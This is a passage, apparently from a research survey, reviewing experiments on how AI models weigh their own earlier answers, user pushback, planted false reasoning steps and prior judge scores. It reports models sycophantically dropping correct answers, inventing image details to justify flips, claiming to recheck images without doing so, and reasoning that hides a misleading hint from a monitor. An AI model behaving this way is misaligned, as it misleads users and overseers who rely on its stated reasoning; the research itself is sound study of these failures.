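The result is also odd because Gemma gave its own answer more weight than another model's, even though only the other model's answer deserved any weight, as a second opinion.

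A model can also repeat an earlier answer that it can't see. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) compares a model's immediate answers with those it gives after writing out full reasoning, and reports that the reasoning often arrives at the same wrong answer. The model's stored knowledge is enough to explain this. Seeing its earlier reasoning seems to add to the effect. In a small experiment in *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a model that reads images and text answered repeatedly with its earlier reasoning and answers in view, and its confidence was close to 100% after one round.

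### Advice is not evidence

The advising model in the experiments and its track record were both made up. Gemma had no way to detect this, so the comparison with Bayes' rule is fair, but real advice comes with a history that a verifier could check. The four models in the table are also old by now, and most of them answered immediately with a single letter, whereas many verifiers write out their reasoning first.

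A more basic limit is that the advice gave the model no evidence to examine. Gemma received only an answer letter and a stated accuracy, whereas GPT-4V could have compared the reading "POLICA" with the police car in the picture. A model's response to such advice may be a poor guide to how it treats a document that shows why it was wrong.

The invented advice comes close to testing for sycophancy, since following another model's advice when it is no more accurate than a coin toss would be sycophantic. Kumaran and colleagues doubt that sycophancy alone explains their results, because a sycophantic model should overweight agreement as well as disagreement, and should not stick to its own answer when that answer is visible. But they suspect that training on human preferences may have made models too ready to defer to opposing advice.

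### Right answers dropped after a denial

Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Calling a Spade a Heart*, tested contradiction alone, without a stated accuracy. They asked seven multimodal models questions about images from eight existing test sets. Whenever a model answered correctly, the user denied it in the next message. For example, after a model correctly said that a photograph showed Grimspound, the user stated that it did not. For multiple-choice questions, the user asserted one of the wrong options, such as "The cat is facing right", which is slightly more than a bare denial.

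GPT-4o's average accuracy fell from 67% to 40%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 70% to 41%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's from 65% to 45%. Only correct answers were challenged, so these drops mean that the three models gave up between 31% and 41% of them. The open model Qwen2-VL-72B was initially more accurate than its smaller 7B version but gave up more of its correct answers (63% versus 47%). On GaslightingBench, a set of 1,287 multiple-choice questions that Zhu and colleagues assembled to test this, the 72B model's accuracy fell from 77% to 15%. The models often invented details of the image to justify the new answer.

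Some of these harmful flips may have been reasonable if the model had guessed its first answer, but Zhu and colleagues didn't measure confidence. The effect of the user's wording is harder to justify. On one test set, Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 57% to 40% when the user described the content of a wrong option, but to 28% when the user only stated that the correct answer was, say, C. The second message gave the model less to consider but lowered its accuracy more, perhaps because it sounds like someone reading from an answer key.

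Newer models still behave this way. Shapira and colleagues tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, along with Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, on exam questions that each model had first answered correctly. All four sometimes switched to a wrong answer that a user endorsed, and they switched more often when the same claim came from an apparently reliable source. Like Gemma, they followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. When the user and an outside source supported different wrong answers, models that switched usually sided with the source.

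Shapira and colleagues tested whether models were merely humouring the user despite having a better answer. In some trials, they told the models that the user would never see the answer, only an independent grader who scored correctness. This made little difference. Training for approval may still have created the habit, but it no longer seems to depend on the user seeing the answer.

They also found that the models shifted especially easily toward a wrong answer when a lookup tool returned it. Most shifted nearly as far when a user merely said the tool had returned it. This matters for verifiers that use tools, because attributing a claim to a tool can apparently make it more persuasive even if the tool never ran.

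### The same note from two sources

A model can be both stubborn and sycophantic because in both cases it gives more weight to who said something than to what supports it. Gemma gave extra weight to its first answer because the answer was its own, and to the wrong option in a denial because a user stated it, although neither came with a reason.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, tested this more directly by changing the source of the evidence but not the evidence itself. If a model's first answer was right, the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If the first answer was wrong, the model received a note with supporting evidence, presented either as a reference note or, with "I think" in front, as the user's own claim. The table shows the results for EX-FEVER, a set of claims to verify and the closest of their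 four data sets to a fact-checker's work.

| Model | Right verdicts dropped under pressure | Wrong verdicts corrected by a reference note | Wrong verdicts corrected by the same note as the user's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 80% | 56% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 87% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96% | 86% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 81% | 46% |

Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 91% of its correct verdicts when a user suggested a different one without giving a reason, but corrected only 56% of its wrong verdicts when a user supplied a passage of evidence. A model can reasonably give less weight to a statement hedged with "I think", since the phrase signals doubt and the user may be wrong, but consistent distrust of users can't explain both results. The comparison is imperfect because the two figures come from different claims, and because the user's suggestion included a verdict, while the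 model had to work out which verdict the passage supported.

Averaged over all four data sets, presenting the note as the user's claim lowered every model's correction rate by 7 to 15 points. It made little difference on TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, but there the models corrected no more than 17% of wrong answers even with the reference note.

### Revision and drift

To judge a change of mind, we need to know what caused it. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) distinguishes revision, in which new evidence changes a belief, from drift, in which a belief changes without new evidence. The paper applies this distinction to users, so drift here means that the model has nudged the user into changing a belief. Its test follows 2,400 simulated people through 10 to 50 conversations each, and the model must track what each person believes about matters such as vaccines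 or politics.

The same distinction works for a verifier. A verdict that changes after a new document has been revised, and one that changes after the third "Are you sure?" has drifted. Myakala and colleagues measure the difference with an Evidence Sensitivity Index:

index = share of evidence sessions with an update − share of no-evidence sessions with an update

An index of 1 means the model updates whenever there is evidence and never otherwise, while a negative index means it updates more readily without evidence than with it. With access to earlier conversations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63, GPT-4o 0.42 and Llama 3 8B 0.19.

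A rough version for a model's own answers comes from subtracting Ma and colleagues' average rate of yielding to pressure from their average rate of correction by a reference note. Qwen3-8B gets 0.37 and Llama 3.1 8B gets −0.10, so pressure moved the Llama model more often than evidence did. (The rates come from different questions, so the exact values mean little.)

Myakala and colleagues also report a trade-off across all seven models they tested, in which models that are better at following real revisions are worse at resisting drift. Their results support this mainly for GPT-4o, which had the best score for revision and nearly the worst for drift. Among the other six, models that did better on one mostly did better on the other. The drift score is also a weak measure. It compares the direction of the model's change with the direction of the user's true change, and if the user's belief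 hasn't changed, the formula gives a perfect score regardless of what the model did.

### The same evidence in a different order

A verifier that reads documents one after another may form its first verdict from the first document, before it reads any that contradict that verdict. Under Bayes' rule, the same evidence should lead to the same confidence regardless of its order.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* tests this with real results from biology, such as measurements of how a drug affects a gene. The model reads a whole list of ten pieces of evidence, then states how probable a hypothesis is. One piece strongly supports the hypothesis and appears first, fourth, seventh or last. The other nine are neutral and stay in the same order.

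The position of the evidence had a small effect. Moving the strong piece of evidence to the front multiplied the odds that Qwen3 gave the hypothesis by about 1.17 with reasoning off, enough to raise a 50% probability to 54%, and by 1.05 with reasoning on. GPT-5.6 Sol showed no clear effect, and Claude Opus 5 gave the evidence slightly less weight when it came first. The researchers' most accurate forecaster, a version of Qwen3 they had trained to output a probability directly without writing any text, also showed the largest effect, a factor of 1.26.

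Even that largest effect would move a 50% estimate by only about 6 points, whereas seeing its own answer moved Gemma by 21 points. The models in the order test had given no earlier answer. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but the gap suggests that having committed to an answer contributes more to a model keeping its verdict than the order of the evidence does.

Conflicting evidence caused more problems than the order of the evidence. The researchers paired a supporting result with an opposing one that was identical except for the direction of the effect, then checked whether the pair moved the model by the sum of what each result did alone. For Qwen3 without reasoning, the resulting odds were off by a factor of nearly 6. The factor was about 2 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 1.4 for Claude Opus 5, and close to 1 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A verifier with an error like that of Qwen3 without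 reasoning can handle a single tool reading sensibly but go badly wrong when a second tool disagrees.

The same study finds that every model overreacts to single pieces of evidence, yet Claude Opus 5's odds on the truth barely rose over sixteen pieces. Both findings can be true if a model's odds shift a lot in both directions and the shifts have little to do with which answer is right. The odds may then end up close to where they began, so a verdict that looks stubborn could have moved a good deal along the way.

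### Does less sycophancy mean more stubbornness?

If a model has a single tendency to change its answers, lowering it will reduce both harmful changes and useful corrections, and a "less sycophantic" model will just be a more stubborn one. Claude Opus 5 fits this account, since it resisted both users and reliable sources.

When Shapira and colleagues tried remedies for sycophancy within single models, trust in users and trust in reliable sources also fell almost in step (the correlation was 0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for open ones). In two small models, they repeated their search for the 1,000 weights that supported sycophancy, using only claims from reliable sources, and about a third of the weights were the same. Repeating the original search with different examples reproduced 70–85% of its weights, so sycophancy and trust in reliable sources share only part of their mechanism.

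Training a model to resist pressure can also make it much harder to correct. Ma and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep correct answers under pressure. On EX-FEVER, the share of right verdicts it gave up then fell by 33 percentage points, but the share of wrong verdicts corrected by a reference note fell by 54 points. This trade-off is common but not inevitable. On PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things, the same kind of training cut yielding by 42 points while corrections rose by 10.

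The results from the untrained models also count against the objection. On EX-FEVER, Qwen3-8B gave in to pressure less often than Llama 3.1 8B (36% versus 91%) but accepted as many corrections from the reference note.

In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) offers an explanation for at least some of the conflicting results: the link depends on how much the model may write before giving its final answer. Lee asked small open models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers exam questions on many subjects, and ARC-Challenge, which covers school science. Lee answered every reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model could then write up to a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words) before giving its final answer.

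| Model and questions | Token limit | Right answers dropped | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 96 | 3.6% | 21.3% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 3.6% | 49.6% | +3.9 |

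With more room, the models corrected two to three and a half times as many wrong answers, while the share of right answers they dropped changed much less. The challenge contained no evidence, so these corrections came from a second look at the question. Chance alone doesn't explain them, because a model that abandoned every wrong answer and picked one of the other three options at random would correct 33%.

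Whether a challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is its initial accuracy, k the share of right answers it drops and c the share of wrong answers it corrects, then

change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak,

which is positive when a is below c / (c + k). For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies, that threshold is 0.432 / (0.432 + 0.136) = 76%, and its initial accuracy was 66%, so the challenges helped. Another small model, OLMo-2 7B, started at 76.6% on ARC-Challenge, just above its threshold of 74.2%, and lost about a point, a difference too small to be sure of.

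Lee also trained a small classifier on the models' internal activations just after the challenge, and it learned to distinguish the wrong answers a model would correct from those it would keep. With short replies, the same classifier helped predict which right answers the model would drop, as expected if one tendency drives both kinds of change. With long replies, adding it to the model's confidence did not improve the prediction. Lee tried to suppress the tendency directly by altering Qwen3-4B's activations while it answered without reasoning. This reduced harmful flips from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced corrections from 13.8% to 1.5%, and accuracy stayed the same.

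The objection therefore seems strongest for models that must answer immediately, as Gemma did in the advice experiments. But Lee's models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the only challenge they received contained no argument or evidence. It is thus unclear whether more room to reason would make Claude Opus 5 more likely to accept a sound correction. Even with long replies, Qwen3-4B abandoned 11% of the correct answers it had given with at least 90% confidence.

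Zhu and colleagues' test can't settle the matter because it challenges only right answers, so a model that never changed its answer would get a perfect score. He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence*, built CoPE-Bench to avoid this problem. It presents each question in six ways: on its own, with a user pushing a correct or an incorrect answer, with information that supports or contradicts the model's first answer, and with incorrect claims and contradicting information together.

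## Vision models that trust their written reasoning over the image

In the advice experiments, the earlier judgement shown to Gemma was a single letter. A multimodal model that reasons before answering has far more of its own text to read. It describes the image, then bases later steps on that description. An error in the description can carry through to the answer even though the image that contradicts it is still in the input.

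Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, tested whether models use the image to catch mistakes in their written reasoning. They planted false statements in the reasoning of ten open multimodal models, all trained to write out a chain of thought.

### The black cap

Researchers can write the first sentence of a model's reasoning and let the model continue. Lyu and colleagues did this with 3,000 questions, split equally among photographs, charts and printed mathematics problems. Each question had a true opening statement about the image and a false one, which changed a single detail and so implied a particular wrong answer. They also used a neutral opening, "Let me carefully examine the image to answer the question", which stated no facts about the image.

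They counted only questions that a model answered correctly both without a planted sentence and with the true one. A model that then answered wrongly after the false sentence could probably still see the detail and solve the problem. The neutral sentence tests whether planted text lowers accuracy regardless of what it says.

Kimi-VL, one of the smaller models, correctly answers "black" to one question about the colour of a cap in a photograph. When its reasoning begins with the false statement that the cap is red, it answers "red". When a written description replaces the photograph, it answers "black" even though the false statement is still there.

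The false statement deserved almost no weight, because the cap itself was still in the input.

On photographs, the ten models kept 94.3% of their correct answers after the neutral sentence. After the false sentence, they gave the right answer 49.8% of the time (which Lyu and colleagues call "recovery") and the answer implied by the false sentence 46.0% of the time ("adoption"). Recovery works like a correction rate, with the false sentence as the wrong first verdict and the image as the correct evidence. The table covers six of the models on the photograph questions. Its last column comes from a smaller set of questions, with the false sentence in the user's prompt instead of the model's reasoning.

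| Model | Recovered | Adopted | Recovered, evidence as text | Recovered, statement in user's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 84% | 13% | 99% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 65% | 33% | 96% | 34% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59% | 36% | 52% | 68% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 46% | 51% | 93% | 24% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20% | 79% | 88% | 64% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 16% | 75% | 61% | 62% |

Models also failed on details that weren't hard to see. When a model had given the right answer a probability of at least 99% without a planted sentence, it still recovered only 47.5% of the time on average. This is limited evidence, because the probability is for the final answer, which comes after the reasoning, and *The Cost of Reasoning* reports that reasoning raises this probability whether the answer is right or wrong. Stronger evidence comes from the 544 photograph questions that all ten models answered correctly unaided,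 where the recovery rate was 56.5%.

Models recovered more often on charts (69.1%) and mathematics (77.6%). Lyu and colleagues suggest this is because a false number tends to produce an odd result and contradicts what is printed on the page, whereas a red cap is as plausible as a black one. Plausibility also seemed to matter in MMKC-Bench.

Recovery improved slowly with model size. In the Qwen3.5 family, recovery on photographs was 14% with 2 billion parameters, 37% with both 4 and 9 billion, and 50% with 35 billion. These results don't cover the leading closed models, because outsiders generally can't insert text into their reasoning.

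### The same evidence in words

Average recovery on photograph questions rose from 50% to 86% when the evidence was given as text. The false statement was the same in both conditions, so a general tendency to stick with what the model has already written can't explain the gap.

The text might have made the task too easy by pointing to the answer. To guard against this, Lyu and colleagues had the descriptions written without access to the question, so the relevant detail sits among many others. For example, one false statement says that a tennis player's black shorts are blue, and the description also mentions a blue racket grip, a blue windscreen and blue netting. When a description left out the crucial detail, the researchers added it in a clause. They recorded these additions for half of the photograph questions, and in that half the advantage of text was 49 points with an added clause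 and still 31 points without one.

A written description may be easier for the model to use than a photograph because the model can compare it directly with the false statement, as with "black shorts" and "blue shorts". The model has to put a photograph into words before it can make that comparison, and the planted sentence has already supplied some words. This would favour detectors such as UniHD, which turn parts of an image into text, although the text reader's output wasn't enough in the police car case.

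Qwen3.6-35B was an exception. In one item, its reasoning began with a planted false statement that a boy's hair was long. When given the photograph, the model located the hair, examined its length and answered correctly. It answered "long" when given a passage that began "A short-haired blond skateboarder", and stopped reasoning right after the planted statement. On the same item, InternVL3.5-8B did the reverse, correcting the error when given the passage but not when given the photograph.

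### Trusting oneself and trusting the user

Moving the false statement from a model's own notes to the user's prompt improved recovery for some models and reduced it for others. On a set of 250 photograph questions, Kimi-VL's recovery rose from 17% to 64%, while Gemma 4's fell from 84% to 37%. The average over all ten models barely changed (47% to 52%), so it hides two different weaknesses. Kimi-VL tended to keep errors from its own notes, while Gemma 4 tended to accept errors from the user, which looks more like sycophancy.

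The older Gemma 3 12B strongly favoured its own visible answer in the advice experiments. Its successor's behaviour suggests that such preferences vary by model and version, so a designer would have to measure them again whenever the model changes.

Recovery also depended on the planted sentence's wording, and fell for almost every model on almost every kind of question when the sentence began "Looking at the image". In an example from Lyu and colleagues, MiMo-VL-7B had to solve 2⁸ = 4ˣ after a false statement that the exponent on the left was 10. With the plain statement, it repeated the 10, then copied the equation correctly from the image and found x = 4. With "Looking at the image" in front, it worked with 2¹⁰ and answered 5. The phrase adds no information about the image, but it may make checking the image again seem unnecessary.

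Presenting the statement as a condition given by the problem lowered InternVL3.5-8B's recovery rate on photographs from 48% to 8% but raised Kimi-VL's from 17% to 54%.

### Looking without checking

One possible explanation is that a model stops using the image once the text seems to answer the question. Lyu and colleagues tested this by replaying the reasoning of four models and measuring their attention to the image over roughly the first 100 tokens after the false statement. Attention weights determine how much a model draws on each part of its input as it writes.

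The models paid almost as much attention to the image when their reasoning ended in the false answer as when it recovered. There was no clear difference in nine of twelve combinations of model and task, and in the other three, attention was 30% to 36% higher when the model recovered. Attention was also concentrated around the object in question. When MiMo-VL-7B adopted a false claim about a photograph, its attention was 3.9 times as dense there as elsewhere in the image, about the same as when it recovered. For InternVL3.5-8B, the figure was 1.5 times when it adopted the claim and 3.1 times when it recovered, so more attention to the object may have helped that model.

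Attention weights show where a model draws information from, but not how it uses that information. Claude and Gemini each labelled 3,000 samples of the models' written reasoning. Among the samples that ended in the false answer, Claude found that 2% mentioned the conflict with the image, and Gemini found that 7% did. The models seem to have attended to the object without comparing it with the sentence. This fits what Lyu and colleagues found when they tested remedies. Strengthening attention to the image did little, a planted reminder to check had mixed effects, and fine-tuning on examples of recovery worked best.

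Most recoveries were also silent. In 55% to 61% of them, the reasoning used the correct fact without mentioning the false one, and only 21% to 26% openly corrected it. Of 2,914 chains of thought that stated the false answer, 742 (about a quarter) still led to a correct final answer, so someone reading only the reasoning would have misjudged those verdicts.

Lyu and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish true planted statements from false ones using the model's internal activations. It was right 74% to 83% of the time on two models. This might suggest that the models' activations reflect the conflict even though their output doesn't, as in Tang and colleagues' experiments. But most of the false statements substitute the colour blue, so the classifier may have partly learned to recognise that word.

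### "Let me check the image again"

Vision-language models (VLMs) often write that they are checking the image. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. After a model had reasoned about one image, the researchers added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to its reasoning and replaced the image with a very similar one that had a different correct answer. They made 800 such image pairs, mainly from mathematics and other exam questions.

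After the swap, the input contains only the new image, so the model has a whole chain of thought that misdescribes what it can see. This is a much longer version of the planted sentence about the cap. The table shows accuracy for the smallest and largest of the Qwen3-VL models. The "Thinking" versions were trained in long reasoning, unlike the "Instruct" versions.

| Model | No swap | Swap, model's own text announces a check | Swap, user asks for a check |
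|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B Instruct | 69% | 47% | 58% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B Thinking | 76% | 37% | 68% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 81% | 61% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 89% | 34% | 85% |

The Thinking versions started out more accurate and ended up less accurate. The Thinking version of ERNIE-4.5-VL had the worst result of the 15 models, falling from 80% to 20%. More reasoning also made the problem worse within a single model. As Shi and colleagues kept more of the first chain of thought, the largest Thinking model's accuracy fell steadily, from 89% with none of it to 34% with all of it.

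The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because a separate user message asking for a check restored most of the accuracy even though the same reasoning was still in the input. Besides directing the model to the image, such a message may also hint that the answer was wrong, as announcing that evidence had been withdrawn may have done in Park and colleagues' selection problems.

Shi and colleagues also checked that their added sentence wasn't causing the low accuracy. Similar phrases appeared in 93% to 97% of the chains of thought that the two Thinking models wrote on their own. When the researchers swapped the image at one of those points, where possible, accuracy was about 35% for both models.

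The models' failure to notice the change is partly understandable. Images don't normally change halfway through a task, and the notes were based on an image the model had really seen, so skipping the second look would usually do little harm. But the results make "let me check the image again" poor evidence that a model checked, which matters to anyone who reads a verifier's reasoning to decide whether to trust its verdict.

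The two studies disagree about the role of attention. Shi and colleagues attribute the failure to too little attention to the image. They found that this attention rose about twice as much after the user's request as after the model's own announcement, and that artificially doubling it raised the smaller Thinking model's accuracy by 18 points. In two of the models that Lyu and colleagues tested, the same change moved recovery by less than 3 points in either direction. The length of the misleading text may explain the difference, because attention to the image may fade over a long chain of thought but has little time to fade after a single sentence at the start. The studies also used different models for these tests, so this explanation remains a guess.

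### Old answers and new mistakes

When a model answers incorrectly after an image changes, it may be repeating its old answer, or it may have noticed the change and misread the new image. In *CHARTOGRAPHER*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) separate these cases in a test of 440 chart questions. They rebuilt each chart as computer code, changed the data to produce ten new versions, and recalculated the correct answers. If a model answered the original correctly but got a new version wrong, they call the error "stale" when the model repeats its original answer and "noisy" when it gives a different one.

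GPT-5.4 correctly answered 70% of the original questions from ChartMuseum, the hardest of the three sources for most models. It scored 72% when the researchers redrew the charts with the same data and 55% when they used new data, so redrawing the charts didn't cause the drop. But the model saw each new chart on its own, without any earlier reasoning, so accuracy can fall this much without any commitment to a written answer. On the other two sources, GPT-5.4's accuracy changed by no more than about three points.

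The swap study mainly measures accuracy, which doesn't distinguish stale errors from noisy ones, so some of the lost accuracy may come from ordinary misreadings. The planted statements in Lyu and colleagues' test make the two easier to separate because each statement implies a specific wrong answer. Roughly nine in ten of the models' wrong answers on photographs matched the planted statement, compared with only about two in three on charts and mathematics. The rest were other mistakes or unfinished answers.

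### Reasoning that reinforces an early answer

An early answer can persist even if nobody planted it. In *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026) let 18 models reason freely, then cut each chain of thought off after every step and measured the probability the model gave each answer at that point. The models often favoured their final answer before the reasoning began or within the first few steps. If that answer was wrong, its probability usually stayed high or rose, while the probability of the correct answer fell.

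The method partly explains this pattern. The researchers grouped the chains by whether the final answer was right, so the two groups were bound to separate by the end. The useful finding is how early they separated. An early answer is not a fault if it is correct, and later steps may rightly confirm it.

To measure whether reasoning helps, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues compared each model's answer without reasoning with its answer afterwards:

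net gain = share of wrong answers corrected − share of right answers overturned

Models trained to reason generally had larger gains than ordinary ones. The Qwen3-VL Thinking models also became steadily more accurate on mathematics problems as the researchers let them use more of their reasoning. But their gains shrank as more of the problem moved from the text into the image. This suggests that they were better at correcting errors in logic than errors in reading the image. That would also help explain why the Thinking models in the swap study were the most accurate on an unchanged image and the least accurate on a changed one.

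A model's written reasoning can also hide whether its answer came from the text or the image. In another test, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues put the whole problem in the image and added a misleading hint as text, for example that a Stanford professor had indicated a particular answer. The models often followed the hint. Another model then read their reasoning and judged whether the text or the image had driven the answer. It had more trouble with models trained to reason, whose long explanations included the hint in what looked like a careful reading of the image.

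An answer that appears repeatedly in the reasoning also becomes more probable simply because it is repeated. *The Cost of Reasoning* describes a model that measured a length as 3 inches when the right answer was 2. Its confidence in the wrong answer rose as the chain of thought converged on it, and ended up higher than when the model answered without reasoning. The near-certainty in the same study's repeated-answering experiment is an extreme case of this effect.

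A masking experiment supports the explanation. The researchers measured how well Qwen3-VL-8B's confidence ranked its right answers above its wrong ones on general-knowledge questions about images, using a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.50 without reasoning and 0.14 with it. Masking every mention of the answer in the reasoning brought the score back up to 0.48, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21.

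The probability a model assigns to its answer is a poor value to use for p, the initial confidence in the rule a > p, because it partly reflects how often the model has repeated itself. A better measure was how often the model reaches the same answer when it reasons again from scratch. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics questions, that measure scored 0.68 with reasoning, while the probability of the answer scored 0.22.

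### False details in reasoning about video

Video gives a model more chances to catch a mistake, because an object may be visible in many frames. In *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) planted errors in reasoning about 100 short clips. They changed an object, an attribute or a relation in the first, second or third step, then had five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters continue the reasoning. They call the tendency to trust the written reasoning over the visual evidence "textual inertia".

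They report that models corrected themselves in less than 10% of cases, but this figure includes only corrections in which the model pointed out the error and cited the video. Models also reached answers that fitted the video by silently ignoring the false detail. When the first step contained a false attribute, the five models on average built on it in 60% of cases, ignored it in 40%, and almost never corrected it openly. Most of that 40% would probably count as recovery by the standard Lyu and colleagues use, which would make the two studies' results much closer than their headline figures. The models built on false objects more often, in 84% of cases where one was planted in the first step.

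Accuracy tended to be higher when the error came later. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the correct statements that had built up before it, not to better use of the video. If so, written reasoning can either help or hurt a model's accuracy, depending on whether its early statements are correct.

### Planted errors and a model's own

A planted statement only approximates an error that the model makes itself. Lyu and colleagues used one because models don't always write down the relevant detail, and when they do, its wording and position vary. Planting gives every model the same claim in the same place.

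The test covers only details the model can see. A model's own false statements are more likely to concern something small, blurred or half hidden, and a second look may produce the same misreading. The model could therefore recover from its own errors less than 50% of the time. But a flat assertion in the first line is an unusual way to begin reasoning, and a model may treat it as part of the task. Its own mistakes may come with signs of doubt or correct details that help expose them, in which case it would recover more often.

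The other experiments are more natural in some respects. In the swap study, the model wrote the misleading reasoning itself, although the mismatch was artificial. Zhu and colleagues chose false details that the tested model considered likely. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues tracked confidence without planting anything, but their measurements don't show whether a wrong answer began with a misread image or a faulty inference. A closer test would put the same question to a model many times, keep the runs in which it misstated a detail it usually got right, and count how many still ended in the correct answer.

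How many answers a model gets wrong also depends on how often false statements get into its reasoning. If 5% of its answers come from reasoning that contains a false statement of this kind, and the model recovers in 20% of those cases, then 4% of all its answers (5% × 80%) are wrong for this reason. If it recovers in 84% of them, the share falls to 0.8%.

For a hallucination detector, e could be much higher, because the detector is given false statements about images to check. If the caption is "The cap is red", the detector may well begin its reasoning by repeating it. Writing "The caption says that the cap is red" would be safer because it doesn't assert the colour, but Lyu and colleagues didn't test a sentence that presents the claim as something to verify.

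## AI judges shown an earlier score or a reviewer's note

Each false statement in the vision tests concerned a single detail. In working systems, an AI judge often receives a complete verdict, such as an earlier judge's score or a reviewer's note that the work failed, and must weigh it against what it can see in the work.

### Earlier scores drawn at random

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested this in a common setup where a judge scores an answer from 0 to 5 and any answer below 4 goes back for revision. They prepared 20 tasks in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions, each with one fixed answer of moderate to good quality. Eight judges scored each answer in three conditions. In the first, they saw only the task, the answer and the scoring guide. The second added a statement that the answer was a revision.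 The third also added an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from 0 to 3.99.

The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in answers accepted (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
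| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Scores fell clearly for most judges, though not for Llama 3.1 8B. The effect was weakest in code review, averaging −0.05, compared with −0.28 to −0.34 for the other tasks.

The random score was unrelated to the answer, but the judges could not know that. A genuine low score for an earlier draft would make the new draft somewhat more likely to be weak, so some downward shift is defensible. A better test of whether a judge treats the score as evidence is whether an earlier 1.0 lowers the new score more than a 3.9 does, since 1.0 is a much worse result.

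### Anchoring in the output probabilities

Printed scores can hide part of an anchor's effect. If the probability of a "4" drops from 95% to 60%, the judge will still usually print a 4. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, therefore measured anchoring in the probabilities themselves, using variations on Tversky and Kahneman's United Nations question and six small, older models such as GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B. For each prompt, the method computes the probability of every answer from 0% to 100%, rescales the 101 values so that they add up to 1, and takes their weighted average:

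expected answer = 0 × p(0) + 1 × p(1) + … + 100 × p(100)

The anchoring effect is a model's expected answer after seeing a high number minus its expected answer after seeing a low one. With anchors of 65 and 10, the median effect across the six models was about 7 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman found a 20-point effect in people, but they used the original question about African countries, which the 7-point figure excludes.

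Kapetanovic and colleagues also looked at the probabilities GPT-4.1 assigned to the first digit of its score on a creative-writing task where the effect was large. Without an earlier score in the prompt, GPT-4.1 gave "5" a probability of 93% and "4" a probability of 7%. With an earlier score, the probability of "4" rose to almost 100%, and was practically the same whether that score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. They call this a threshold-like pattern, because the response depends on whether an earlier score is present and hardly at all on its value.

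A judge weighing the score as evidence would respond differently. GPT-4.1 may have treated any score below 4 as a previous rejection. Telling it that the answer was a revision lowered the average less, from 5.00 to 4.80, compared with 4.36 when the prompt included a score. But the prompt with the score also included an attempt number, so the score may not account for the whole difference.

The threshold pattern also doesn't hold across all tasks and models. On a summarising task, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score, which is ordinary anchoring. Of three Llama models the researchers examined in the same way, only the smallest showed part of the pattern.

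### An old label in an industrial system

Kapetanovic and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 judge 441 cases from a working system that checks messaging campaigns for prohibited content. People had sorted each case into one of three categories. The system's original classifier, based on Llama 3 8B, had got 219 right and 222 wrong.

On the classifier's 222 mistakes, GPT-4.1 gave the right label 21.6% of the time when it couldn't see the old label and 11.3% when it could. On the other 219 cases, the researchers showed it a false label instead. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these correctly without a label, and it switched to the false label on 17 of those 167 (10.2%).

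GPT-4.1 had some reason to give weight to the old labels. These figures imply that it was right on about 215 of the 441 cases by itself, which made it no more accurate than the classifier it was checking. But even without seeing the old label, GPT-4.1 made the same error as the classifier on 66% of the 222 cases, so agreement between them was weak evidence that either was right.

### A false note about finished work

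In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges that could gather hard evidence, unlike a judge scoring an essay, which has little except its own opinion to check an earlier score against. AI agents had attempted tasks from five data sets, covering databases, files, web research, command-line work and software repairs. Each judge received a full record of what the agent had done and tools suited to the task, such as database queries or web searches, then decided whether the agent had succeeded. Each data set has its own automatic method for determining the correct verdict.

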